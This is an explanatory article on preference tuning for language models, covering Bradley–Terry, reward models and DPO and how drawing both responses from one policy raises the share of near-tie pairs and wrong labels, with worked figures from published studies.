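# How the choice of response pairs determines the share of hard-to-judge preference comparisons

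## How preference comparisons are made and used

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a large body of text, then fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The model can then follow instructions, but Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that its answers can still be unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe. To correct this, developers collect comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Further training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. When people do the judging, the approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

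Comparisons are more practical than scores out of ten. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while experiments on synthetic tasks showed comparisons to be almost as useful. Whoever builds the dataset has to decide where the two responses in each comparison come from. That decision largely determines how many pairs are so close in quality that judges cannot reliably agree on which response is better.

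### From a prompt to a training pair

A developer sends the prompt "Write me a short poem about a goldfish" to the policy, which is the language model being trained. The policy writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each one at random according to a set of probabilities, so sending the same prompt twice usually produces two different poems. The two poems form a response pair.

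A judge then compares the responses. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking saves reading time, since four ranked responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. For NVIDIA's dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people instead judge each pair on a six-step scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better. NVIDIA keeps the three judgements that agree most closely and rounds their average.

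The judge can also be a model. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a large open model score each response separately from 0 to 9, then built pairs from the scores. The difference between two scores, called the score margin, estimates the actual difference in quality between the responses.

Most of this detail is dropped before training, usually leaving only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even projects with an eight-point preference scale have reduced it to a binary signal. The label "chosen" means only that the judge preferred that response to the other. Both goldfish poems may be bad, or both answers to a factual question may be wrong.

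### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from such choices, a developer needs some assumption about how choices relate to quality. Nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In its original form, Lambert explains, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is written as $e^{r}$, the model becomes

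$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,A) - r^*(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, and $r^*$ is the true quality of a response, which nobody observes directly. The difference inside the brackets is the quality gap, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives about 73%, and a very wide gap gives nearly 100%. A near-tie is a pair whose gap is too small for judges to agree reliably.

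The formula is compact, but it assumes a good deal:

- Each response to a given prompt has a single, fixed quality, the same for every judge.
- Only the difference counts. Adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes no probability, so the scores have no absolute meaning and do not carry over from one prompt to another.
- The size of the gap alone determines how much judges disagree. Two poems that differ in one word and two that have nothing in common are equally hard to judge, provided the gap is the same.
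- Preferences fit together. If judges favour A over B by three to one and B over C by two to one, they must favour A over C by six to one.
- The judge always picks a winner. Allowing for "no difference" takes an extended model.

Real preferences break most of these rules. *Lecture 8*, from the course published alongside Lambert's book, lists several ways: preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular when the material is complex, and have many dimensions that the model reduces to one number. The last of these matters particularly for close pairs. Suppose one goldfish poem is funnier and the other better crafted. Judges might split evenly because they are all guessing, or because half firmly prefer humour. Bradley–Terry assigns a gap of zero in both cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the model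 as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. That seems about right, as the model is useful but its errors are not random.

### Fitting a reward model

The classical way to use the comparisons is to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. The developer takes a copy of a language model, typically the SFT model, and replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number. This new model scores both responses in a pair. Training then adjusts its parameters, $\phi$, to reduce the loss

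$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the unknown true quality $r^*$ replaced by the estimate $r_\phi$. If the reward model scores the two poems equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen poem scores two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression on score differences.

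The loss does not include the true quality gap between the two responses. A label on two nearly identical poems that a judge struggled to compare has the same form, and initially the same weight, as a label on a poem paired with gibberish. If the judge picked the worse poem, training raises its score instead of the better poem's.

How well preference comparisons work in practice depends on the judges as well as the model. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Reward models trained on some groups of labelers predicted those labelers' preferences 72.4% of the time and other labelers' preferences 69.6% of the time. So the reward models matched a labeler's choice about as often as another labeler would have.

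The reward model then replaces the judge. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy to raise its scores. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from a reference model, normally the SFT model it started as. Without it, the policy can drift into text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

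### Direct preference optimization

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. Their starting point is that the penalised objective just described has a known best solution: the ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Read backwards, this means that the reward of a response equals a constant times the logarithm of how much likelier the ideal policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the policy itself:

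$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

averaged over the dataset, as with the reward model. The symbols are as follows:

- $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are again the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters $\theta$, writes response $y$ to prompt $x$.
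- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, which stays frozen.
- $\Delta(y)$ is how much likelier the policy makes response $y$ than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the tie to the reference model. Meta used 0.1 for its Llama 3 models.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

The quantity $m$ is the DPO margin, which measures how much more the trained policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. Suppose training has made the chosen poem twice as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected poem half as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is then about 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-likelihood, so it can also fall while both poems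 become less likely, as long as the rejected poem's likelihood falls by a larger factor. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues also worked out how much each pair changes the policy during training. One factor is a weight, $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's DPO margin. At the start, the policy is usually identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, whatever its quality gap. As training goes on, the weight shrinks for pairs that the policy orders as the label does (to about 0.05 at a margin of three) and grows for pairs that it orders the other way. This is sensible if the labels are right, but a wrongly labeled pair keeps a high weight until the policy learns the wrong order.

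### On-policy, off-policy and iterative training

On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the model in training. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as another company's model or an old version of the model in training. Many practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts responses from a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier version) as on-policy, and Lambert reports that the term often covers the whole current family of models.

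Whether data are on-policy is a separate question from whether the two responses come from the same model. A same-policy pair has two responses from one model, while a cross-model pair has one response from each of two models. If a developer buys pairs of poems, and another developer's chatbot wrote both poems in each pair, the pairs are same-policy but the data are off-policy.

Responses sampled before training begins also become outdated, because they are on-policy at the first update and slightly less so after each one. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether this matters by comparing a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs with one they retrained on fresh outputs as the policy changed. Human labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh data 71% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts. The two policies did about equally well at continuing a text in a given style,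 so the benefit of fresh data seems to depend on the task.

Iterative training is the usual compromise between a fixed dataset and constant resampling. In iterative DPO, developers sample responses from the latest policy, have them judged, run DPO on the new pairs, and repeat with the updated policy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six such rounds, with new human annotations in each. Meta's team trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches, so that the data resembled the policy's current output. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that such schemes are, strictly, only partly online, because new data arrive in batches. Each round also requires new generation and labelling, which *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*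 (2026) identifies as the main cost.

### Where the second response comes from

Textbook accounts of RLHF tend to take the pairs as given. Recent work such as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats their selection as a design problem in its own right. Given a first response, there are four common ways to get a second:

- Sample the same model again. The standard DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues draws both responses from the reference model and gives them to human labelers.
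- Ask another model. For part of the training data of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers took every chosen response from Qwen3 32B and every rejected response from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The difference in size stands in for a judge.
- Change the temperature or the selection rule. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and a selection rule picks two responses out of a larger batch. In the version of online DPO in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them all, and the highest and lowest scorers become the pair.
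- Alter a response on purpose. Lambert's example is the goldfish poem with an added demand that each sentence start with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the demand and once without it, then files both poems under the full prompt. The poem written without the demand serves as the rejected response.

These methods can produce very different quality gaps. Two samples from one model are often close, and Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that comparisons between similar outputs have no unambiguous right answer, even for judges who understand the task the same way. When choosing among four responses, the researchers themselves agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. As the models improved during the development of *Llama 2* (2023), annotators rated a markedly larger share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure". Two different models can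 also produce similar responses. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered two answers from different test versions with almost the same content.

A developer could avoid close pairs, and the Llama 3 team did discard pairs with similar responses. But a policy that already writes competent poems may learn little from comparing one with gibberish, and under DPO a pair has little further effect on training once the policy orders it correctly by a wide margin. Such a policy is more likely to learn something new from a pair of decent poems, but judges also make the most mistakes on these pairs. The value of including close pairs therefore depends on whether the policy gains more from the distinctions they teach than it loses to their unreliable labels.

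## Quality gap, similarity, disagreement and mislabelling

Researchers often call a preference pair close, hard, ambiguous or noisy as if these words meant the same thing. They can refer to four different things:

- The quality gap is how much better one response is than the other.
- Textual similarity is how much wording the two responses share. A program can measure it without judging either response.
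- Disagreement means that different judges, given the same pair, pick different responses.
- A wrong label means that the recorded preference names the response of lower quality.

Two responses with nearly the same wording tend to be about equally good, judges often disagree about which is better, and many of the resulting labels are wrong. But each of these properties can occur without the others, so a developer who deletes pairs with similar wording may still keep pairs with unreliable labels.

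### Similar wording and similar quality

Suppose a prompt asks for a proof that $a^2+b^2 \ge 2ab$. One response starts from the fact that $(a-b)^2$ cannot be negative, expands it to $a^2-2ab+b^2$, and moves the middle term to the other side. Another response is identical except that it expands the square to $a^2+2ab+b^2$, from which the conclusion does not follow. A judge who skims will miss this one-character difference, but the quality gap is large because only the first response is a proof.

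Two poems about a goldfish, one a limerick and the other a sonnet, may share almost no words and still be equally good. A filter that removes similarly worded pairs would keep these poems even though neither is better, and would discard the proofs even though one is clearly better.

Pairs like the two proofs also occur in real data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). To build it, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from a single model and used automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, to establish which were correct. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones, so every pair had a clear winner. At first, some models' answers to the programming questions were almost all identical, so the researchers had to ask for explanatory comments to get more variety. Even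 then, the best reward model picked the working program only 74% of the time. Claude 3.5, acting as a judge, picked the correct answer in 86% of the mathematics pairs but the working program in only 54% of the programming pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the quality gap alone determines how often judges err. A working program should be far better than a broken one, just as a correct answer to a mathematics problem is far better than an incorrect one. One could keep the formula by defining quality as what the judges perceive, but then a small gap would no longer mean that the responses are about equally good.

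PPE also contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Frick and colleagues reported separate results for pairs with similar responses, on which accuracy was barely lower. The most accurate judge, an ensemble of language models, matched the human vote on 68.15% of the similar pairs, against 68.59% of all pairs. A few reward models did slightly better on the similar pairs. Close pairs may still be harder to judge. The paper does not define "similar", and its accuracy figures leave out every vote for a tie, which removes many of the pairs in which users saw no difference.

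A small study that does define its categories also found that wording matters little. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sorted 150 response pairs by whether the prompt had one correct answer or several, and by whether the two responses were paraphrases of each other. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the study compared these estimates with a reward model's predictions. The correlation was almost the same for paraphrases (0.63) as for distinct responses (0.64), though the first figure is rough because only 26 pairs were paraphrases. The correlation was much lower for prompts with several correct answers (0.57) than for prompts with one (0.80).

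### Disagreement and error

Someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and covers factors to consider, while the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some judges prefer the detail and others the short answer. They may all be quite sure of their choice, and none of them has made a mistake.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. They counted a pair as divided if annotators picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.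 Those annotators clearly saw a difference, so it would be wrong to describe these pairs as too close to call.

The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting, unclear prompts and taste in creative writing were also frequent causes. Errors in a response, which one annotator might miss or forgive and another might not, contributed to only 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

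Score margins are a poor guide to whether annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's one-to-five ratings. The model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 where they had significant preferences in opposite directions. Most of the pairs with opposing preferences would look fairly easy to someone who saw only the scores.

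Asking the same judge again helps separate random error from a difference in values. A judge who was guessing will sometimes switch, whereas one who likes short answers will probably pick the short answer again. Adding judges reduces random error. If each judge errs independently 27% of the time, a majority of three errs about 18% of the time. If people want different things, extra votes only measure how many people are on each side. Whether the minority's labels are wrong depends on whom the model is for, because a label that is correct for the average user may be wrong for a user who wants detail.

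Vague instructions can also cause disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified political texts and had 13 language models do the same under identical rules. The models disagreed with one another much more on the texts that had divided the three researchers. When the researchers wrote clearer rules for one task and repeated it, their own agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifying texts is a different task from comparing two responses, but judges of the necklace answers would probably also disagree less if they were told how much length to allow.

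The equally good poems raise another problem, because neither label can be wrong if neither poem is better. A judge who has to choose will pick each poem half the time, so the label will be arbitrary. Taken literally, the definition of the mislabel rate gives a dataset of only exact ties a rate of zero, even though its labels contain no information about quality. Nakamura and colleagues face the same problem with texts that have no correct category, and they report a range, counting all such texts first as correctly labelled and then as mislabelled. Suppose a fifth of the pairs in a dataset are exact ties and 10% of the rest have wrong labels. The mislabel rate is then between 8%, if no label on a tie counts as wrong, and 28%, if every one does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, half of the labels on ties in effect count as wrong, which gives 18%.

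### From quality gap to error rate

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the quality gap. The error rate at that gap is therefore

$$\varepsilon(g) = 1-\sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong. If they err independently, this happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$.

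| Quality gap | Wrong labels | Agreement between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 53% |
| 1 | 27% | 61% |
| 2 | 12% | 79% |
| 3 | 5% | 91% |

The 50% in the top row is best read as a limit. As the gap shrinks towards zero, one response is still better, but judges pick it barely more than half the time. The scale also depends on the judges, because a gap of one means a difference that they detect 73% of the time. With more careful judges, the same two responses would be further apart on this scale.

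A dataset contains pairs with many different gaps. If $f(g)$ describes how common each gap is, the mislabel rate is the error curve averaged over the dataset:

$$M = \int_0^\infty \varepsilon(g)\, f(g)\, dg$$

The judges determine $\varepsilon$, but the choice of response sources determines $f$. If 80% of the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 0.5 and the other 20% have a gap of 2, about 33% of the labels will be wrong. If the proportions are reversed, the same judges working just as carefully will get about 17% wrong.

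The mislabel rate depends on how the quality gaps are spread as well as on their average. If every pair has a gap of 1.5, judges get 18% of the labels wrong. If half the pairs have a gap of 0.5 and half a gap of 2.5, the average is still 1.5 but the rate rises to 23%. The mislabel rate falls steeply as the gap grows from zero and then flattens, so narrowing the gap for half the pairs adds more errors than widening it for the other half removes. A few very easy pairs can therefore give a dataset a large average gap even when most of its labels are unreliable.

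Researchers can measure agreement more easily than mislabelling, and they can use the model to roughly estimate the mislabel rate from the agreement rate. If every pair had the same gap, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers would imply a mislabel rate of about 16%. If the pairs were instead a mix of exact ties and pairs too obvious to get wrong, the rate would be about 27%, counting half the labels on ties as errors. Any other mix of gaps gives a rate between these two.

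This calculation may underestimate the mislabel rate when judges share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, because they will agree with one another while making the same mistakes. When judges disagree because they value different things, it counts some legitimate preferences as errors, which can make the estimate too high.

### How accuracy changes with the gap

The model predicts that a judge will make more mistakes as the gap narrows. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this for GPT-5 using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four ordinary responses from Llama models and one deliberately bad response. Each response had a reference score between zero and one as a stand-in for true quality.

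GPT-5 compared the two responses directly on a sample of 7,000 pairs. As predicted, its accuracy rose steadily with the difference in reference scores, from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, these accuracies correspond to gaps of about 0.7 and 2.8, but we can infer little about the exact shape of the curve from these two end points. The reference scores are also imperfect, and small errors in them are most likely to reverse the order of responses with similar scores, so GPT-5 may have been right in some of the cases counted as wrong.

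Landesberg also had GPT-5 score each response separately from 0 to 100. How often these scores agreed with the reference depended on which pairs were compared. Leaving out ties, the scores put two ordinary responses in the same order as the reference 67.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% when one of the two was the deliberately bad response and 88.2% across all pairs.

The separate scores also produced many ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the 0–100 scale, and 59.8% of the 7,000 pairs received equal scores. When it compared the responses directly and could call a tie, it did so for only 3.9% of pairs. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference favoured one response. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Dropping every pair with tied scores would therefore have removed thousands of pairs that the same judge could label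 fairly well by direct comparison.

Scoring responses separately sometimes works better than comparing them directly. In smaller tests, Landesberg had judges pick the best of four responses, either by scoring each one or by comparing every possible pair. Scoring gave better choices for both GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts) and GPT-5 (40 prompts).

Landesberg has less evidence on same-policy pairs alone. In a pilot, Llama-3.3-70B wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each response. The scores tied in 69.4% of the 144 pairs. GPT-4.1-mini's top choice matched that of the stronger GPT-5.2 only 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random picks.

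The 69.4% may not be the share of near-ties among samples from one model, because a high tie rate may result from a judge reusing a few round numbers. In the main experiment, GPT-5 gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of ordinary responses, although only one in six of those pairs came from the same model with the same instructions. The pilot also used a different judge and very few prompts, so it cannot show whether same-policy pairs tie more often than others.

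### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Published estimates of label noise vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that are implausible given a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.4% |
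| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures are for labels on single responses, not pairs. For the three datasets with the lowest figures, Pan and colleagues split the ratings into two classes at the median, so a response just above the median counts as good and one at the median as bad. A flag means that a response seems to be in the wrong class, not that a judge preferred the worse of two responses.

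HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, which probably explains much of their high figures. Whether a response won depends on the response it was compared with, so a decent answer can beat a poor one but lose to an excellent one. A classifier that sees each response on its own doesn't have the other response to compare it with, and many of its predictions will disagree with the labels even if every comparison was correct. SHP's figure therefore doesn't show that nearly half of its preferences are reversed.

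The low figures need just as much care. Cleanlab looks for labels that break the pattern in the data, so it will tend to miss mistakes that annotators make consistently, such as rewarding length over accuracy. A low figure also doesn't show that judges agreed. What the publisher removed beforehand can also matter. Zhang and colleagues report that the original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, which they had to restore to study the disagreements. To estimate the mislabel rate of a set of pairs, researchers need either pairs with a known winner, like PPE's working and broken programs, or several independent votes on each pair.

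## Two responses drawn from one policy, and the effect of repeated rounds

When both responses in a pair come from one policy, any quality gap between them is due to chance. The size of that gap depends on how much the policy's responses to the prompt vary in quality.

### A simple model of the gap

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation $s$ on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the developer samples two responses independently, their variances add:

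$$r^*(x,A) - r^*(x,B) \sim N(0,\,2s^2)$$

This difference averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, or about $1.41s$. The quality gap $g$ is the size of the difference regardless of sign. The share of pairs with a gap below some threshold $t$ is

$$P(g<t) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For this calculation, a near-tie is a pair with a gap under 0.5, where a judge picks the worse response at least 38% of the time. If $s$ is 0.5, the fraction in the brackets is 0.71, $\Phi$ is 0.76, and 52% of pairs are near-ties. Averaging the judge's error rate over all the gaps gives a mislabel rate of about 37%.

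If two models have the same spread in response quality but different averages, the difference in quality between their responses centres on the gap between the averages instead of zero. The table compares several cases.

| Source of the pair | Spread $s$ | Near-ties | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 1 | 28% | 27% |
| One policy | 0.5 | 52% | 37% |
| One policy | 0.25 | 84% | 43% |
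| Two models, averages 0.5 apart | 0.5 | 42% | 34% |
| Two models, averages 2 apart | 0.5 | 2% | 14% |

The judges are equally careful in every row. With one policy, small gaps are always more common than large ones, however varied the responses are. Even if $s$ were 2, about 17% of the labels would be wrong, more than in the last row. Most of the errors in that row come from pairs with a gap near 2, where a judge errs 12% of the time. Using a second model helps little if it is about as good as the first.

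These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The values of $s$ are illustrative, and would be larger with more careful judges.
- Every prompt has the same spread. If $s$ were 0.25 on half the prompts and 0.75 on the other half, near-ties would rise from 52% to 60%, though the mislabel rate would stay at about 37%.
- Quality varies smoothly. Answers to a mathematics problem are closer to two groups, right and wrong. If the policy is right with probability $p$, the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer is $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than half.
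- The developer uses the first two responses. Sampling many and keeping the best and worst gives wider gaps.

### How often people agreed on same-policy pairs

Ziegler and colleagues had this problem in their 2019 experiments, where labelers chose the best of four responses. The researchers noted that similar outputs played a large role in training because the responses mostly came from a single policy. They also kept the temperature below 1, which makes a model's outputs less varied. Labelers agreed with the researchers on the best response only 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 25% for guessing.

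Similar outputs were not the only cause, because the labelers and the researchers also had different ideas of quality. In a follow-up project at OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their labelers more closely and kept checking their judgements. They also reported how often the researchers agreed with one another on different kinds of pairs of Reddit summaries:

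| Pair | Agreement between researchers |
|---|---|
| Two high-temperature samples from one policy trained with reinforcement learning | About 65% |
| Two samples from one supervised model | 73% (±4) |
| A high-temperature sample from a supervised model and the human-written summary | About 80% |

The method used in the previous section for InstructGPT's labelers converts these agreement rates into rough mislabel rates. At 65% agreement, between 23% and 35% of one researcher's labels would be wrong, depending on how the gaps are spread; at 80%, between 11% and 20% would be. The true rates may be higher, because Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which a judge expressed indifference, and those are probably the closest ones.

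The normal model can also be fitted to these figures. With $s$ at 0.5, as in the first example, two judges would agree only about 55% of the time, so these summaries varied more in quality. Agreement of 65% fits an $s$ of about 1.1, which gives about 25% near-ties and 26% wrong labels. Agreement of 73% fits an $s$ of about 1.7. Taken at face value, reinforcement learning reduced the spread by about a third, but the margin of error is wide and the two sets of samples may have used different temperatures.

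The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed with one another. This suggests that many pairs contained a difference that a single quick reading missed. However, some of the agreement may be one person giving way to another, and the discussed cases may not have been the hardest.

Other pairs forced labelers to choose between coverage and accuracy. In one case, a Reddit user was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother to help, and was having trouble with the bridal party. One summary from the supervised model mentioned both problems but wrongly said the user was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only a fear of crying and offending the future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. Stiennon and colleagues picked this example from ten disputed comparisons to show the trade-off,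 so it may not be typical.

Same-policy pairs made up 41% of the final dataset (26,831 of about 64,700 pairs, summed from the paper's list of sources). Of these, 8,665 came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, and researchers agreed least on pairs of this kind. Another 44% of the dataset compared a model's summary with the human-written one, and the remaining 15% compared summaries from different models or sampling methods. The researchers had no systematic plan for this mix and chose whatever seemed best at the time.

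### Similar responses can still be useful

More recent chatbots also produce similar responses when sampled repeatedly. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, compared pairs generated by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many different models. They measured two things:

| | UltraFeedback | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of chosen and rejected response | 0.64 | 0.86 |
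| Log-probability of chosen response | −361.5 | −107.8 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −461.1 | −110.4 |

The similarity score comes from a model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The log-probabilities measure how likely Mistral was to write each response. Because they depend on length, Shen and colleagues also divided them by length. By that measure, Mistral gave a typical token in its own responses a probability of about 76%, whether chosen or rejected. For UltraFeedback, the figures were about 32% for chosen responses and 15% for rejected ones. Mistral would therefore have been almost equally likely to write either response in a self-generated pair, while neither response in an UltraFeedback pair was typical of it.

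From this, Shen and colleagues conjectured that a reward model would struggle to rank self-generated responses accurately. They did not measure how often it ranked them wrongly. Similar responses can differ greatly in quality, as the two proofs in the previous section illustrate. They also conjectured that DPO reacts too strongly when separating two similar and very likely responses, and that this is why models trained in rounds write longer and less informative answers. The increase in length was measured, but this explanation for it is a hypothesis.

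Despite the similarity, the self-generated pairs made better training data. Shen and colleagues used the same prompts for both sets and had one reward model, PairRM, rank all the responses. They then trained Mistral on 60,000 pairs from each set and tested the resulting models on two benchmarks in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model.

| | UltraFeedback responses | Self-generated responses |
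|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 20.8% | 23.7% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval (characters) | 1,623 | 2,198 |

Much of the 8.8-point gain in the first row probably reflects the judge's preference for longer answers, since adjusting for length shrinks the gain to 2.9 points. The remaining gain shows that the self-generated pairs were of some use. Each pair consisted of the best and worst of several responses to a prompt, as ranked by PairRM, which should have made the gap between them wider than in a random pair. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well training would work with two responses taken at random.

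### Why near-ties become more common

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, using newer versions of the model to write the responses as the project went on. Annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response. Over these batches, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, as noted in the first section, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Close pairs were also the hardest for Meta's helpfulness reward model, which agreed with annotators on only 54.7% of held-out helpfulness pairs rated negligibly better or unsure, compared with 80.7% of those rated significantly better.

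Meta's explanation was that annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good responses. The two responses came from different variants of Llama 2 at varying temperatures, so these were not strictly same-policy pairs. But the variants were probably improving together, and the normal model predicts many near-ties whenever two models have similar average quality.

Over the same weeks, the prompts became harder, the group of annotators grew, and the responses may have become less varied. Each of these changes could raise the share of close ratings, so the rise cannot be attributed entirely to better responses.

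**Higher quality.** Better responses are not necessarily closer in quality. The exponential factor in DPO's ideal policy, described in the first section, is $e^{r/\beta}$ up to a constant. If the reference model's quality follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, multiplying by this factor gives

$$e^{-(r-\mu)^2/2s^2}\times e^{r/\beta}\;\propto\; e^{-\left(r-\mu-s^2/\beta\right)^2/2s^2}$$

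This is the same bell curve moved up by $s^2/\beta$. The responses get better, but the typical gap between two samples doesn't change, so the share of near-ties stays the same however many rounds the developer runs.

That changes if quality has an upper limit. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a mathematics problem are right, and each round of training triples the odds of a right answer. Over three rounds, the share of right answers rises from 50% to 75%, 90% and then 96%, while the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer falls from 50% to 38%, 18% and then 7%. Most of the other pairs contain two right answers, which may differ only in clarity or style.

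Something similar happened with Olmo 3, the open model from the first section. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 versions of the model. On a set of school mathematics problems, the version before fine-tuning was right on 56% of attempts, and the final version trained to reason step by step was right on 93%. If every problem were equally hard, the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer would drop from 49% to 13%. Both figures are upper limits because some problems are easier than others.

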